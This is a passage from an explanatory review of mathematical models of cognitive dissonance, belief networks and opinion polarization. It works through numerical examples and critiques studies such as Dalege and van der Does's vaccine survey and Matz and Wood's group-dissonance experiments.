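|---|---|---|
| My friend's friend is my friend | + + + | +1, balanced |
| My enemy's enemy is my friend | − − + | +1, balanced |
| My friend's friend is my enemy | + + − | −1, unbalanced |
| My enemy's enemy is my enemy | − − − | −1, unbalanced |

The same arithmetic works for ideas. Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn (2024), in *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks*, imagine Bob, a tennis fan who admires Roger Federer (+), detests match-fixing (−) and believes that Federer has nothing to do with it (−). The product of the three signs is +1. If Bob's friends then persuade him that Federer fixed a match, the last sign becomes positive and the product becomes −1. Bob can restore balance by rejecting the accusation, ceasing to admire Federer, or deciding that match-fixing isn't so bad. Each of these reverses one sign, and balance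 theory doesn't predict which he will choose.

In a larger network, a link usually belongs to several triads, so changing it can balance some and unbalance others. If every idea is linked to every other and all triads are balanced, the ideas form either one group with only positive links, or two groups with positive links inside each and negative links between them. A perfectly consistent set of beliefs can therefore be crude, with everything good on one side and everything bad on the other.

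A few mistaken links can also lead a person to many wrong beliefs. Vaccario and colleagues describe a model by Medo and colleagues of someone who starts with a few beliefs and works out the rest from the links, accepting claims that fit a belief they already hold and rejecting claims that conflict with it. If 10% of the links have the wrong sign, a belief five links away from a correct starting point will be right about 66% of the time, and one ten links away about 55% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. In Medo's model, the beliefs became less consistent as the network grew, unless the person formed independent opinions about a fixed share of the claims.

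### Constraint satisfaction

In this form of balance theory, a belief is either positive or negative, and all beliefs are equally easy to change. In 1996 the psychologists Thomas Shultz and Mark Lepper published a model of dissonance that removes both limits. It is a constraint-satisfaction model, which searches for values that meet as many competing demands as possible. Each cognition has an activation, a number that shows how strongly the person holds it, and each link between cognitions has a strength. Two cognitions with a positive link are consonant if their activations are similar, and two with a negative link are consonant if their activations differ.

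The cognitions take turns to change. On a scale from −1 to +1, a simplified version of the rule is

change = r × (sum of each neighbour's activation × its link) × (distance to the end of the scale)

If the sum is positive, the distance is to +1, and if it is negative, the distance is to −1. The number r represents Festinger's idea of resistance and is small for cognitions that resist change, though the modeller has to choose each value.

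We can apply this to a student in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment who privately rates the dull task at −0.2. The cognition "I said it was fun" has a fixed activation of +1 and a link of 0.5 to the rating, and r for the rating is 0.2. In the first round the rating rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.12, and after ten rounds it reaches 0.58. If the student also has the cognition "I was well paid", it has an activation of +1 and a link of −0.4 to the rating, because the money already explains the lie. The sum is then 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the rating rises from −0.2 to only 0.02 after ten rounds.

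This reproduces the difference between the $1 and $20 groups, but only because we chose a negative link for the payment. Shultz and Lepper simulated several classic dissonance experiments, and they also based their links on their reading of each situation. The 39-laboratory replication suggests that having no choice, another supposed excuse, should have a link of about zero. Such a model is easier to test if the links come from data.

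### Energy and temperature

Dalege and van der Does (2021), in *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs*, estimate the links from survey answers. Their equations come from the physics of magnets, in which neighbouring particles tend to line up because this lowers their energy. The energy of belief i is

Hᵢ = −Σ ωᵢⱼbᵢbⱼ

Here bᵢ is the person's position on belief i, from −1 (complete disagreement) to +1 (complete agreement), and the sum runs over all the other beliefs j. The coupling ωᵢⱼ is positive if the two beliefs support each other and negative if they conflict, and its size shows how strongly. High energy means that the belief fits badly with the others. The chance that a person who reconsiders the belief will change it is

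1 ÷ (1 + exp(βΔH))

where ΔH is the energy after the change minus the energy before it. The number β is the inverse of the temperature, which measures randomness. A low temperature (high β) means that people nearly always make changes that lower the energy.

Suppose a woman believes that vaccines are safe (+1), but not that they are effective (−1) or that companies care only for profit (−1). "Safe" and "effective" have a coupling of 0.3, and "only for profit" has a coupling of −0.2 with each of them. The energy of "effective" is

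−[0.3 × (+1) × (−1) + (−0.2) × (−1) × (−1)] = 0.5

If she decides that vaccines are effective after all, the energy becomes −0.5. ΔH is then −1, and with β at 2 the chance of the change is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. With β at 0 it is 50%, because energy no longer makes any difference. The same calculation for each belief gives:

| Belief she reconsiders | Energy now | Energy if she changes it | Chance of change (β = 2) |
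|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are effective | 0.5 | −0.5 | 88% |
| Vaccines are safe | 0.1 | −0.1 | 60% |
| Companies care only for profit | 0 | 0 | 50% |

She will probably come to believe that vaccines are effective, which would make all three beliefs consistent. But if she reconsiders safety first, she may decide that vaccines are unsafe. If she then reconsiders companies, there is an 83% chance that she will come to distrust them, which would also make all three beliefs consistent. The favourable and unfavourable sets of beliefs are equally consistent, so we can't predict from the energy alone which she will end up with.

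If she reconsiders one randomly chosen belief at a time, in the long run she holds one of these two consistent sets 68% of the time when β is 2 and 97% of the time when β is 5. When β is 0, she holds one of them 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations are consistent.

Dalege and van der Does interpret a high β as attention. They expect someone who thinks about their beliefs to notice inconsistencies, feel uncomfortable and resolve them. This interpretation is reasonable when β is high but odd when it is low. With β at 0, someone who pays no attention to vaccines reverses their opinion in half of the model's updates to it. A real person who never thinks about vaccines probably keeps the same opinion.

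A high β can also preserve an inconsistency. Suppose a person has four beliefs in two pairs, with a coupling of 1 within each pair and a single coupling of 0.3 between the pairs. The person agrees with both beliefs in one pair and disagrees with both in the other. Reversing the belief that connects the second pair to the first would satisfy the weak link but break a strong one, raising the energy by 1.4. This happens 20% of the time with β at 1, and less than 0.1% of the time with β at 5. People might keep their religious and scientific beliefs apart in this way, because changing any one belief would raise the energy, even if changing several would lower it.

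### The survey on vaccines and modified food

Dalege and van der Does tested their model on Americans with at least slight doubts about the safety of childhood vaccines or genetically modified (GM) food. They analysed 979 people who completed all three waves of a survey, 549 on GM food and 430 on vaccines. Twelve questions asked for people's own views, such as whether the product was natural, good for children or approved of by God. Another eight asked what percentage of doctors, relatives and friends, journalists and other groups considered the product safe.

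Everyone answered these 20 questions once in the first wave, twice in the second and once in the third. Between the two rounds in the second wave, most people read a short message saying that scientists had found no evidence of harm. One of several versions added that most scientists supported the product, and another added that information about it was public. A control group of 191 people read no message.

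The couplings are partial correlations, which measure how closely two answers go together after accounting for all the others. The strongest was about 0.3. Dalege and van der Does estimated them from the whole group and applied the same couplings to everyone. In support of this choice, they found that beliefs that went together across people also tended to change together within people. But shared couplings cannot represent Festinger's point that dissonance differs from person to person. Someone who thinks a food can be unnatural and perfectly safe gets a high energy score only because other people rarely combine those views.

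People with higher energy before the message tended to change their own views more after it. The correlation between energy and the size of this change was 0.12 for GM food and 0.16 for vaccines, so energy accounts for about 1% to 3% of the variation in how much people's views changed. Across the nine groups that read messages, the correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.30 and was statistically significant in two. Average energy fell after the message, by d = 0.34 for GM food and 0.33 for vaccines.

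Energy didn't predict the direction of change. Although every message favoured the product, 46% of people became more favourable and 42% became more sceptical. Dalege and van der Does call the increased scepticism a backlash, and suggest that people take whichever route to consistency is easiest. The model could in principle predict that route, since it gives a probability for every possible change, but they leave testing this to future work.

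Dalege and van der Does also asked how comfortable, bothered and at ease people felt. If energy measures dissonance, people with high energy should feel worse. This held for people with neutral or favourable views of GM food, but not for those with unfavourable views. Dalege and van der Does suggest that the sceptics felt uncomfortable because they knew that scientists were running the survey. A simpler possibility is that people who dislike GM food are uneasy about the food itself. The most enthusiastic supporters would then have the lowest energy and the least unease, which gives the correlation the model predicts. The most hostile opponents would have low energy but a lot of unease, which would cancel or reverse the correlation among opponents.

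### Could measurement noise produce these results?

People don't answer a survey exactly the same way twice, even if their beliefs stay the same. Suppose one person firmly agrees with two beliefs that have a coupling of 0.3, and answers 0.8 to both every time. The energy is −0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.19, and the answers never change. Another person has no opinion and ticks boxes at random. This person's energy averages zero, because pairs of answers that agree and pairs that disagree cancel out, but the answers change from one round to the next. The second person has the higher energy and the larger change, though neither has changed their mind. In a survey that includes some people of each kind, energy and change will be positively correlated, and a correlation of 0.12 or 0.16 wouldn't require many people of the second kind.

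Random answers would also explain why nearly as many people moved away from the message as towards it. Each person's score is an average of twelve answers, so a one-point slip on one question counts as a change. We can't tell how much of the 42% is backfire without knowing how many people in the control group, who read nothing, also became more sceptical.

The drop in average energy is harder to explain by careless answering. If people answered equally carelessly both times, some would look more consistent in the first round and others in the second, and the average would stay the same. Something must have differed between the rounds. It may have been the message, but people had also answered the same questions shortly before. They may have understood the questions better by then, or become bored and given similar answers to everything, which lowers the energy when most of the couplings are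 positive.

The temperature estimates make this explanation more plausible. Dalege and van der Does calculate temperature from how strongly people's answers correlate, and it fell during the survey. The sharpest drop came between the first wave and the start of the second, before anyone had read a message. They attribute this to attention, which they didn't measure. Fewer careless answers would also lower the estimated temperature, because random errors weaken the correlations between questions, which raises the estimate.

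Dalege and van der Does excluded the control group when they compared energy with change. If energy fell as much in that group and predicted change as well, then the message caused neither result. But even a comparison that included the control group might not separate noise from dissonance. Their theory implies that answering questions draws attention to one's beliefs, so dissonance could also explain a fall in energy in the control group. To separate the two, researchers could ask some questions twice in the same round to measure how carelessly each person answers, then check whether energy still predicts change among people who answer carefully.

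### The Networks of Beliefs theory

The 2021 model treats a belief about what doctors think like any other belief. Dalege, Galesic and Olsson (2024), in *Networks of Beliefs*, separate three kinds of dissonance:

- personal dissonance, among a person's own beliefs
- social dissonance, between a person's own belief and what they think someone else believes
- external dissonance, between what they think someone else believes and what that person really believes

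Each has its own energy. For a belief b about one issue, and one friend, the energies are

personal = −τb − Σ ωⱼbbⱼ

social = −ρbs

external = −αsf

Here, s is what the person thinks the friend believes, and f is what the friend really believes. The numbers ω, ρ and α are couplings, and τ stands for lasting outside influences such as the news. With more issues or friends, the energies are added together.

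The amount of attention that a person pays to each kind of dissonance determines how much of it they feel. Two equations give the felt dissonance that affects the person's own belief and the felt dissonance that affects their belief about the friend:

own belief: β(personal) × personal energy + β(social) × social energy

belief about the friend: β(social) × social energy + β(external) × external energy

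A belief can take seven values from −1 to +1. To update it, the model weights each value by 1 ÷ (1 + exp(ΔD)), where ΔD is the change in felt dissonance if the belief moved to that value. The probability of moving to a value is its weight divided by the sum of the weights.

Suppose Nadia thinks GM food is unsafe (b = −1). She also thinks GM crops harm the environment, which supports her view with a coupling of 0.4. But she believes her friend Omar thinks GM food is safe (s = +1), and ρ is 1.

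| | Attention mostly to personal dissonance (2 and 0.5) | Attention mostly to social dissonance (0.5 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt dissonance if she says "unsafe" (−1) | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Felt dissonance if she says "safe" (+1) | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| Chance that her next answer is on the "safe" side | 38% | 51% |

If she paid no attention to either kind, the chance would be 43%, since three of the seven values are on that side.

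Nadia can also reduce her dissonance by changing her belief about what Omar thinks. Suppose he actually thinks GM food is safe, and α is 1.4. If her attention is 2 for social dissonance and 0.5 for external dissonance, she feels least dissonance when she believes that Omar agrees with her. If she focuses more on what he actually thinks, so that her attention to external dissonance rises to 2, she feels least dissonance when she sees his opinion correctly. The theory can therefore describe people who reduce dissonance by misjudging their friends' opinions, which a model without separate beliefs about other people can't do.

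All these energy formulas multiply beliefs together, which favours extreme opinions. With a coupling of 0.3, two supporting beliefs at 0.2 have an energy of −0.012, while two at 1 have an energy of −0.3, even though both pairs agree perfectly. Measured by squared distance, both pairs would have zero dissonance. Dalege and colleagues argue that extreme beliefs are less ambiguous and so may satisfy the need for consistency better. They also simulated six ways of measuring disagreement, and only multiplication produced the split into two extremes that they saw in their survey data. This is a reason to use multiplication to fit that pattern, but it also means that part of the tendency to extremes comes from the choice of formula, before people in the model interact with anyone who disagrees.

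### Two surveys of attention and dissonance

Dalege and colleagues tested the theory in two surveys from 2022, neither of them preregistered. In the first, they asked 973 Americans what they thought of GM food and what five people they knew thought of it. In the second, they asked 669 Americans about GM food, flu vaccination and climate change. Each of these participants nominated a friend, who reported their own opinions, so the researchers could compare what participants thought their friends believed with what the friends reported.

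In the first survey, people with higher personal energy reported more conflict about the issue (a standardized coefficient of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship), and people with higher social energy reported more conflict with the people they knew (0.55). Each kind of energy had little or no relationship with the other kind of conflict. These results support the distinction between personal and social energy better than the 2021 survey supported the link between energy and discomfort. But one question about personal conflict asked whether people had completely mixed reactions to GM food. It isn't very surprising that people who give mixed answers also say they have mixed reactions, and they can know this about themselves without minding it.

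The results for external dissonance were much weaker. In the second survey, the gap between what people thought a friend believed and what the friend actually believed didn't reliably predict discomfort about that gap (0.03). The corresponding figure for social dissonance was reliable but small (0.07).

To measure attention, the researchers asked people how important it was to them that their beliefs didn't conflict. People who rated this as more important had lower personal energy and more extreme opinions about GM food, and their opinions changed less after they read that it was safe. All three results fit the theory, but they are less independent than they look. Because energy is calculated by multiplying beliefs together, people with strong, consistent opinions have low energy by definition. They may also say that consistency matters because their beliefs are already consistent. And some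 people tick the ends of every scale, which would make them look both attentive and extreme. An experiment that made some people think about their inconsistencies and distracted others would test the theory more directly.

### How a population of such people can polarize

Dalege and colleagues also simulated 100 people in two communities with few links between them. Each person had ten beliefs of their own, and beliefs about what their contacts thought. When people paid little attention to any dissonance, opinions stayed moderate. When they paid a lot of attention to social and external dissonance but little to personal dissonance, either everyone agreed on an extreme view or the communities took opposite extremes, depending on small differences in the starting opinions. When people paid a lot of attention to personal dissonance, their opinions also became extreme, but both extremes appeared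 within each community.

In another simulation, outside influences pushed two groups of 15 people in opposite directions while attention to all three kinds of dissonance gradually rose. Two people in the same group had a 35% chance of being linked. When the chance of a link between people in different groups was 0% or 1%, the groups always polarized. At 10%, they polarized about half the time and otherwise agreed. At 35%, when group membership no longer affected who talked to whom, they always agreed. Dalege and colleagues compare this with American election surveys, in which interest in campaigns and extreme ratings of candidates have both increased over several decades. But much else changed over those decades, and the simulation starts with influences that push the two groups apart.

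People can polarize without talking to each other at all. In a model by Zafeiris (2022), in *Opinion polarization in human communities can emerge as a natural consequence*, each person has two attitudes, a₁ and a₂, and hears news that connects them. K is +1 if the news presents the two things as allies and −1 if it presents them as opponents. The news changes the coherence of the person's beliefs by

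C = a₁ × a₂ × K

Positive coherence strengthens both attitudes and negative coherence weakens them, in each case by C times a random number between 0 and 1. Small random shocks also affect the attitudes.

Suppose Lena likes a minister (0.5) and vaccination (0.4), while Tom dislikes both (−0.5 and −0.4). They both hear that the minister has endorsed vaccination. C is 0.2 for each of them. If the random number is 0.5 and we ignore the shocks, Lena moves to 0.6 and 0.5, and Tom to −0.6 and −0.5. The gap between their views of vaccination grows from 0.8 to 1.0. Their views have moved in opposite directions, which the simple version of Bayes' rule can't produce. Someone who liked the minister but disliked vaccination would come to feel less strongly about both, until a shock pushed one attitude across zero and the two began to reinforce each other.

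Even the initial difference between Lena and Tom may be unnecessary. *Opinion polarisation in social networks driven by cognitive dissonance avoidance* (Kovács, Zafeiris and Palla, 2024) starts with people who have identical beliefs. A conversation about two topics strengthens the association between them in the listener's mind. The listener then tries out random changes of attitude and tends to keep those that make the whole set of beliefs more coherent. The coherence of a pair of topics is the product of the two attitudes and their association, multiplied by a penalty d if the attitudes have opposite signs. For example, suppose someone with an attitude of 0.5 to a health adviser and −0.8 to smoking learns that the adviser smokes. If the association rises to 0.6 and d is 2, the pair's coherence is 2 × 0.5 × (−0.8) × 0.6 = −0.48. Liking the adviser less would bring this closer to zero.

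In the model by Kovács and colleagues, people who start out identical gradually become different because they happen to discuss different topics. They also strengthen their ties with people whose attitudes resemble their own and weaken their other ties. Depending on the penalty and on how readily people befriend their friends' friends, the population can agree, split into many groups or form opposed camps. The model doesn't need a separate rule to make people move away from opponents, because avoiding dissonance already has that effect.

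### Why consistent beliefs resist persuasion

Aiyappa and colleagues' model shows how consistency can protect a set of beliefs. As in Bob's case, the beliefs are the links between ideas, with strengths from −1 to +1. When someone hears another person's version of a belief, theirs changes according to

new belief = old belief + 1.5 × (belief heard) + (product of the other two beliefs in the triad)

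and the model cuts off any result beyond −1 or +1. The 1.5 is the strength of social influence in their main simulations, and random noise is added in some versions. Someone with the unbalanced beliefs −1, +1 and +1 who hears +1 for the first belief goes to −1 + 1.5 + 1 = 1.5, which the model reduces to 1. A single message has reversed the belief.

If someone with the balanced beliefs +1, +1 and +1 hears −1 for the first belief, that belief drops only to 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5. If the next message is −1 for the second belief, that one falls to 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. Another −1 for the first belief takes it to 0.5 − 1.5 + 0 = −1, and another for the second brings that to −1 as well. Moving this person to the rival balanced set therefore takes four opposing messages, and a single supporting message after the first would have restored the original beliefs.

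In the simulations, even a few dissenting contacts gave a person with unbalanced beliefs a fair chance of converting. For a person with balanced beliefs, the chance stayed low until a large share of their contacts dissented, then rose steeply. As a result, a consistent set of beliefs spread best through random networks when it replaced inconsistent beliefs. When it had to replace another consistent set, tightly knit groups helped, because their members heard the new ideas from several people.

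Similarly, in an earlier model by Rodriguez and colleagues, which Vaccario and colleagues also review, a minority with more coherent beliefs needs fewer committed members to overturn the majority view. Small groups with unusual but coherent beliefs can also survive within a well-connected society if people care more about consistency than about agreeing with others. In both models, beliefs can be coherent without being true, so a consistent conspiracy theory has the same protection as a consistent scientific theory.

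The balance between keeping one's own beliefs consistent and agreeing with friends may be unstable. In Galesic and colleagues' model, a fixed number w sets how much weight people give to their friends' opinions. Hewson and Fang (2024), in *Evaluating internal and external dissonance of belief dynamics in social systems*, let w vary, so that people give more weight to whichever is more uniform, their own beliefs or their friends' opinions. In the simulations, w always ended at 0, where people became consistent and ignored their friends, or at 1, where they agreed with their friends and ignored their own inconsistencies. Following one source makes it more uniform, so people then give it even more weight. Hewson and Fang take this result as a sign that the model lacks some opposing force, since real people continue to care about both consistency and agreement.

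Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2023), in *Multi-topic belief formation through bifurcations over signed social networks*, use mathematical proof instead of simulation. In their model, which they connect to the Networks of Beliefs theory, people become opinionated through a bifurcation, a point at which a small change in some quantity changes how the whole system behaves. For example, suppose a person has one belief, and their next opinion is tanh(u × present opinion), where tanh is a function that levels off at −1 and +1. If u is 0.8, a slight leaning of 0.1 fades to zero. If u is 1.5, the same leaning grows to 0.86, and a leaning of −0.1 grows to −0.86. Bizyaeva and colleagues derive conditions under which a network settles into one of several stable patterns of belief, and conditions under which opinions keep swinging back and forth.

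These models show that a desire for consistency could be enough to polarize a population, but not that it polarizes real ones. Direct evidence would require following people's beliefs and contacts over time. Vaccario and colleagues, whose review covers friendships, alliances and markets as well as beliefs, find that the evidence for balance is strongest for individual triads and weakest for whole networks. Conclusions about a whole network also depend on how researchers measure balance and what they compare it with. A triad is balanced if it has three positive links or only one, so if 80% of a network's links are positive and the signs are random, about 61% of its triads will be balanced on average. A researcher who assumed that positive and negative links were equally likely would expect only 50%, and would wrongly conclude that the network tends toward balance.

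## How do models represent discomfort at disagreeing with other people?

Disagreement between people is the easiest kind of dissonance to put into an equation, because the model needs only one opinion per person. Modellers assume that discomfort increases with the distance between opinions, and that each person adopts the opinion that minimizes their own discomfort. If discomfort grows quickly with distance, people average their opinions and usually end up agreeing, but if it grows more slowly, they may disagree forever. Experiments suggest that disagreement is uncomfortable, but they haven't established how fast the discomfort grows. People can also relieve it without changing their minds, for instance by listening to someone else instead.

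### Disagreement as a cost

Suppose person i holds opinion xᵢ and gives weight wᵢⱼ to the opinion of person j, as in the averaging rule. The person's social dissonance is

Cᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|^α

where the exponent α sets how fast the cost grows with distance. To update, the person treats everybody's current opinion as fixed and moves to the value with the lowest cost. The sum includes the person's own current opinion, with weight wᵢᵢ, so changing one's mind has a cost too.

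Groeber, Lorenz and Schweitzer set out this general approach in 2014. They showed that several existing models of opinion change, though they look quite different, all describe people who minimize this kind of dissonance. They also noted that the people in such models choose rationally, whereas real people may reduce dissonance without being aware of it.

If α is 2, the cost of moving to a new opinion z is Σ wᵢⱼ(z − xⱼ)². This is lowest where its slope, 2Σ wᵢⱼ(z − xⱼ), is zero. Because the weights add up to 1, that happens at

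z = Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ

which is the averaging rule.

If α is 1, moving up by one point brings the person one point closer to everyone above them and one point further from everyone below, however far away those people are. The move is worthwhile as long as the people above have more than half the weight. The person therefore stops at the weighted median, the opinion with no more than half the weight on either side.

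For example, suppose someone gives equal weight to the opinions 0, 1 and 10.

| Opinion chosen | Cost if α = 1 | Cost if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.67 | 33.67 |
| 1 (the median) | **3.33** | 27.33 |
| 3.67 (the mean) | 4.22 | **20.22** |
| 10 | 6.33 | 60.33 |

If the 10 becomes 100, the mean rises to 33.67 but the median is still 1.

In averaging models, people shift more in response to opinions further from their own, so one person can move a whole connected group to any opinion by taking a more and more extreme position. In *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics*, Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019) consider this a serious fault and propose the median rule instead.

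Mei and colleagues say that no widely accepted psychological theory favours an exponent above or below 1, so they adopt 1 as a "neutral hypothesis". They also cite research on extremeness aversion, the tendency to choose the middle one of several ordered options. This research gives the median some independent support, though choosing between products isn't much like changing one's mind about a political issue.

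### Why the exponent matters for consensus

Ana, Ben and Cleo all converged to 40 under the averaging rule, but they never move under the median rule. Ana gives half of her weight to her own opinion of 80 and half to Ben's opinion of 20, so each point she moves towards Ben adds as much discomfort as it removes. Ben and Cleo also give half of their weight to their own opinions. In Mei and colleagues' model, people who face a tie stay as close as possible to their current opinion.

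Whole groups can hold out in the same way. Mei and colleagues call a set of people cohesive if each member gives at least half their weight to the set, themselves included. Once the members of a cohesive set agree, outsiders can't change their minds. Consensus is certain only if every cohesive set would draw in everyone else, one outsider at a time. In simulations, larger and more tightly clustered groups were less likely to reach consensus, which matches everyday experience better than the averaging rule's predictions do.

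Xu, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Convergence and consensus analysis of a class of best-response opinion dynamics* that with any exponent above 1, everyone in a strongly connected network eventually agrees, as they do under averaging. Agreement is no longer guaranteed at the "neutral" value of 1.

In practice the border is less sharp, because agreement can take a very long time. Suppose there are two pairs of people, one at 20 and the other at 80. Each person gives 60% of their weight to their own pair and 40% to the other, and all four update at once. If α is 2, the pairs move to 44 and 56 in one round, and the gap shrinks from 60 to 12. If α is 1.1, the gap takes about 20 rounds to halve. If α is 1.01, it takes more than 100 quadrillion rounds to halve, so although the pairs are certain to agree eventually, they would not do so within a lifetime.

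When the exponent α is below 1, the first few points of disagreement add the most discomfort, so a person is most comfortable agreeing exactly with somebody. Suppose a person gives 45% of their weight to an opinion of 0, 10% to 1 and 45% to 10. The median is 1, but if α is 0.5, the least uncomfortable opinion is 0. Xu and colleagues prove that when α is 1 or less, the least uncomfortable opinion is always one that somebody already holds. They also show that opinions may never settle if α is below 1. In their example, three of six people never change their minds, and the other three influence each other in a loop that keeps their opinions rising and falling forever.

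### A test of the median rule

Mei and colleagues compared the two rules using data from an earlier online experiment. Groups of six anonymous people answered 30 questions with little time for each. Each question asked them to estimate either how many dots in an image were a certain colour or what proportion of the image was a certain colour. Each question had three rounds, and after each round everyone saw all six answers and could revise their own.

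The researchers used two rules to predict each person's third answer from the group's second answers. Both rules gave all six answers equal weight because the participants were anonymous.

| | Counting dots | Estimating proportions |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 71 | 55 |
| Predictions | 2,130 | 1,650 |
| Reduction in median error when using the median rule | 46% | 50% |

In the counting task, half of the median rule's predictions were within about 7% of the answer the person gave, compared with about 13% for averaging.

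Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers handled ties. Six equally weighted answers have two middle values, and the researchers assumed that people choose whichever is closer to their own answer. The median rule therefore predicts that the two people in the middle won't move, while averaging usually predicts that they will. If people often keep their answers, this difference favors the median rule. Mei and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing versions of both rules in which people partly stick to their own opinions, and the median rule still did better.

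The test doesn't show that discomfort caused people to change their answers. Suppose the six estimates are 40, 45, 50, 60, 70 and 200 dots. The mean is 77.5, which is higher than five of the six estimates. Someone who only wanted to be right would suspect that the person who said 200 had miscounted, and would stay near the middle of the estimates. Discomfort that grows in proportion to the distance from other people's answers would lead to much the same behaviour.

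Dot counting is also unlikely to produce much dissonance. Festinger expected disagreement about testable facts to cause little dissonance, because people have physical evidence for their answers as well as other people's opinions. The participants saw the dots only briefly, so their evidence was weak, but they also had little reason to care what strangers thought of their counting. An experiment could separate the desire to be right from the desire to avoid discomfort by telling some participants that the other answers came from equally accurate computer programs. Those answers would be just as useful for getting the count right, but disagreeing with them should be less uncomfortable.

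### Is disagreement uncomfortable?

Matz and Wood (2005), in *Cognitive Dissonance in Groups*, measured the discomfort people feel when they disagree with a group. In their first experiment, 189 students gave their opinions on issues such as gun control and abortion. For each student, the researchers picked an issue on which the student had a strong opinion, and showed the student invented answers attributed to the rest of the group, either all on the student's side or all on the other side. The students then rated how uneasy, tense and bothered they felt, from 1 to 7.

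| What students expected to do | Discomfort if others agreed | Discomfort if others disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Not meet the group | 2.28 | 2.63 |
| Discuss the issue | 2.58 | 3.30 |
| Discuss it until they agreed | 2.46 | 3.43 |

Disagreement made students more uncomfortable overall, but the difference was small and not statistically significant among those who didn't expect to meet the group. Some of the discomfort may therefore have been dread of an argument.

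To test this, Matz and Wood asked 48 students to act as jurors and told them that the other jurors disagreed with their verdict. Average discomfort was 3.58 among students who had chosen their verdict freely and 2.45 among students who believed that the experimenter had assigned them a position, which was always the one they already held. Both groups expected to face jurors who disagreed with them, so Matz and Wood concluded that the discomfort came from dissonance rather than fear of conflict. But a student with an assigned position can tell the other jurors that it wasn't their choice, which should also make the argument less frightening. The result also needs replication because each group had only about 16 students, and the choice instructions in the much larger 39-laboratory study had practically no effect on discomfort.

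These experiments don't determine the exponent α. Matz and Wood compared agreement with strong disagreement, and two points can't show whether a curve bends. Researchers could estimate α by showing people opinions at many different distances from their own and measuring their discomfort each time. They would have to repeat this for several kinds of issue, because the exponent may differ between judgments about dots and opinions about abortion.

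Discomfort also didn't lead to much opinion change. In the first experiment, Matz and Wood asked students who expected a discussion what position they would take in it. Most (57%) gave exactly the same answer as before, and those who faced disagreement didn't change more than those who faced agreement. They had all started with strong opinions, which may explain why they changed so little. The cost function could represent this with a large weight on a person's own opinion, but then something other than opinion change has to relieve the discomfort.

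In a third experiment, with 181 students, Matz and Wood compared three possible remedies. They had some mock jurors change their verdict, led others to believe they had persuaded the jury, and had others join a new jury. In each case, half of the students ended up agreeing with their jury.

| Remedy | Discomfort before and after, agreement reached | Discomfort before and after, agreement not reached |
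|---|---|---|
| Changing one's own verdict | 2.72 → 1.79 | 2.46 → 2.23 |
| Persuading the others | 3.54 → 2.17 | 3.08 → 2.66 |
| Joining a new jury | 2.96 → 1.99 | 2.92 → 2.37 |

All three remedies reduced discomfort more when they produced agreement. Persuading the others or joining a congenial jury also made students feel happier, while giving in didn't. This suggests that people would rather not be the ones to change their minds. But the researchers decided which remedy each student used, so the experiment can't show what people would choose for themselves. McKimmie's 2015 review, also called *Cognitive Dissonance in Groups*, notes that research on dissonance in groups is limited because most studies have concentrated on individuals.

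### Changing whom one listens to

Many models let people change their contacts as well as their opinions. Gargiulo and Huet (2009), in *Opinion dynamics on a group structured adaptive network*, base such a rule partly on Matz and Wood's experiments. Their simulated population has 5,000 people in 500 groups. Everyone knows all the members of their own group and, on average, about five people outside it. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and a number ε represents tolerance. At each step, a person does one of two things:

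- They talk to someone they know. If their opinions differ by less than ε, they meet halfway, and otherwise neither changes.
- They compare themselves with their group. If their opinion differs from the group's average by more than ε, they leave and join a group in which they already know somebody. The chance of choosing a particular group is proportional to 1 minus the distance between its average and their own opinion.

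Suppose Priya is at 0.9, her group's average is 0.5 and ε is 0.3. Her distance from the average is 0.4, which is more than ε, so she leaves the group. If she knows people in two other groups, with averages of 0.6 and 0.4, those groups score 0.7 and 0.5. She joins the closer group with probability 0.7 ÷ 1.2, or 58%.

Letting dissatisfied people change groups makes consensus easier to reach. The population reliably agrees when ε is at least about 0.3, compared with about 0.5 when people can't change groups. In a fixed network, most people quickly converge on the centre, leaving behind a few extremists whose opinions are too far away for the majority to influence. If dissatisfied extremists can move, they often find a group with slightly closer opinions, whose members then draw them towards the centre.

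The result depends on people joining groups that still contain a range of opinions. Chen, Wang and Tsourakakis, in *Polarizing Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, use a rule that gradually removes that range. Opinions run from −1 to +1, and after each round of averaging, everyone changes the weights they give to others:

new weight = old weight + η × (own opinion) × (other person's opinion)

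The number η sets the speed of change. A weight that falls to zero or below is permanently removed, and the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose Mia is at 0.5 and gives equal weight to Noor, at 0.8, and Otto, at −0.6. If η is 0.5, Noor's weight becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 and Otto's becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. After rescaling, these are 67% and 33%. If nobody's opinion changes, Otto's share falls to 17% in the second round and 2% in the third, and Mia stops listening to him in the fourth.

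Chen and colleagues prove that if the process settles, people who aren't neutral typically listen only to their own side. They also simulated 200 people in two communities, with five stubborn people holding an opinion of +1 in one and five holding −1 in the other. Within about 20 rounds, the network had split into two camps with no links between them. The stubborn people and the two communities made a split likely from the start, but the same population polarized much less when its weights were fixed.

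Under this rule, whether two people grow closer or drift apart depends on which side each is on, not on how far apart they are. People at 0.1 and 0.9 grow closer, while people at 0.1 and −0.1 drift apart even though they nearly agree. A rule based on the social cost function would do the opposite.

Chen and colleagues attribute their rule to confirmation bias. *Opinion dynamics model based on the cognitive dissonance* uses dissonance to explain similar behaviour, in which people reject those with distant opinions and connect with those who think alike. A rule makes the same predictions whichever motive it is attributed to, and people might also drop a contact because they find the person rude or badly informed. Observing who stops listening to whom therefore can't show which motive is responsible.

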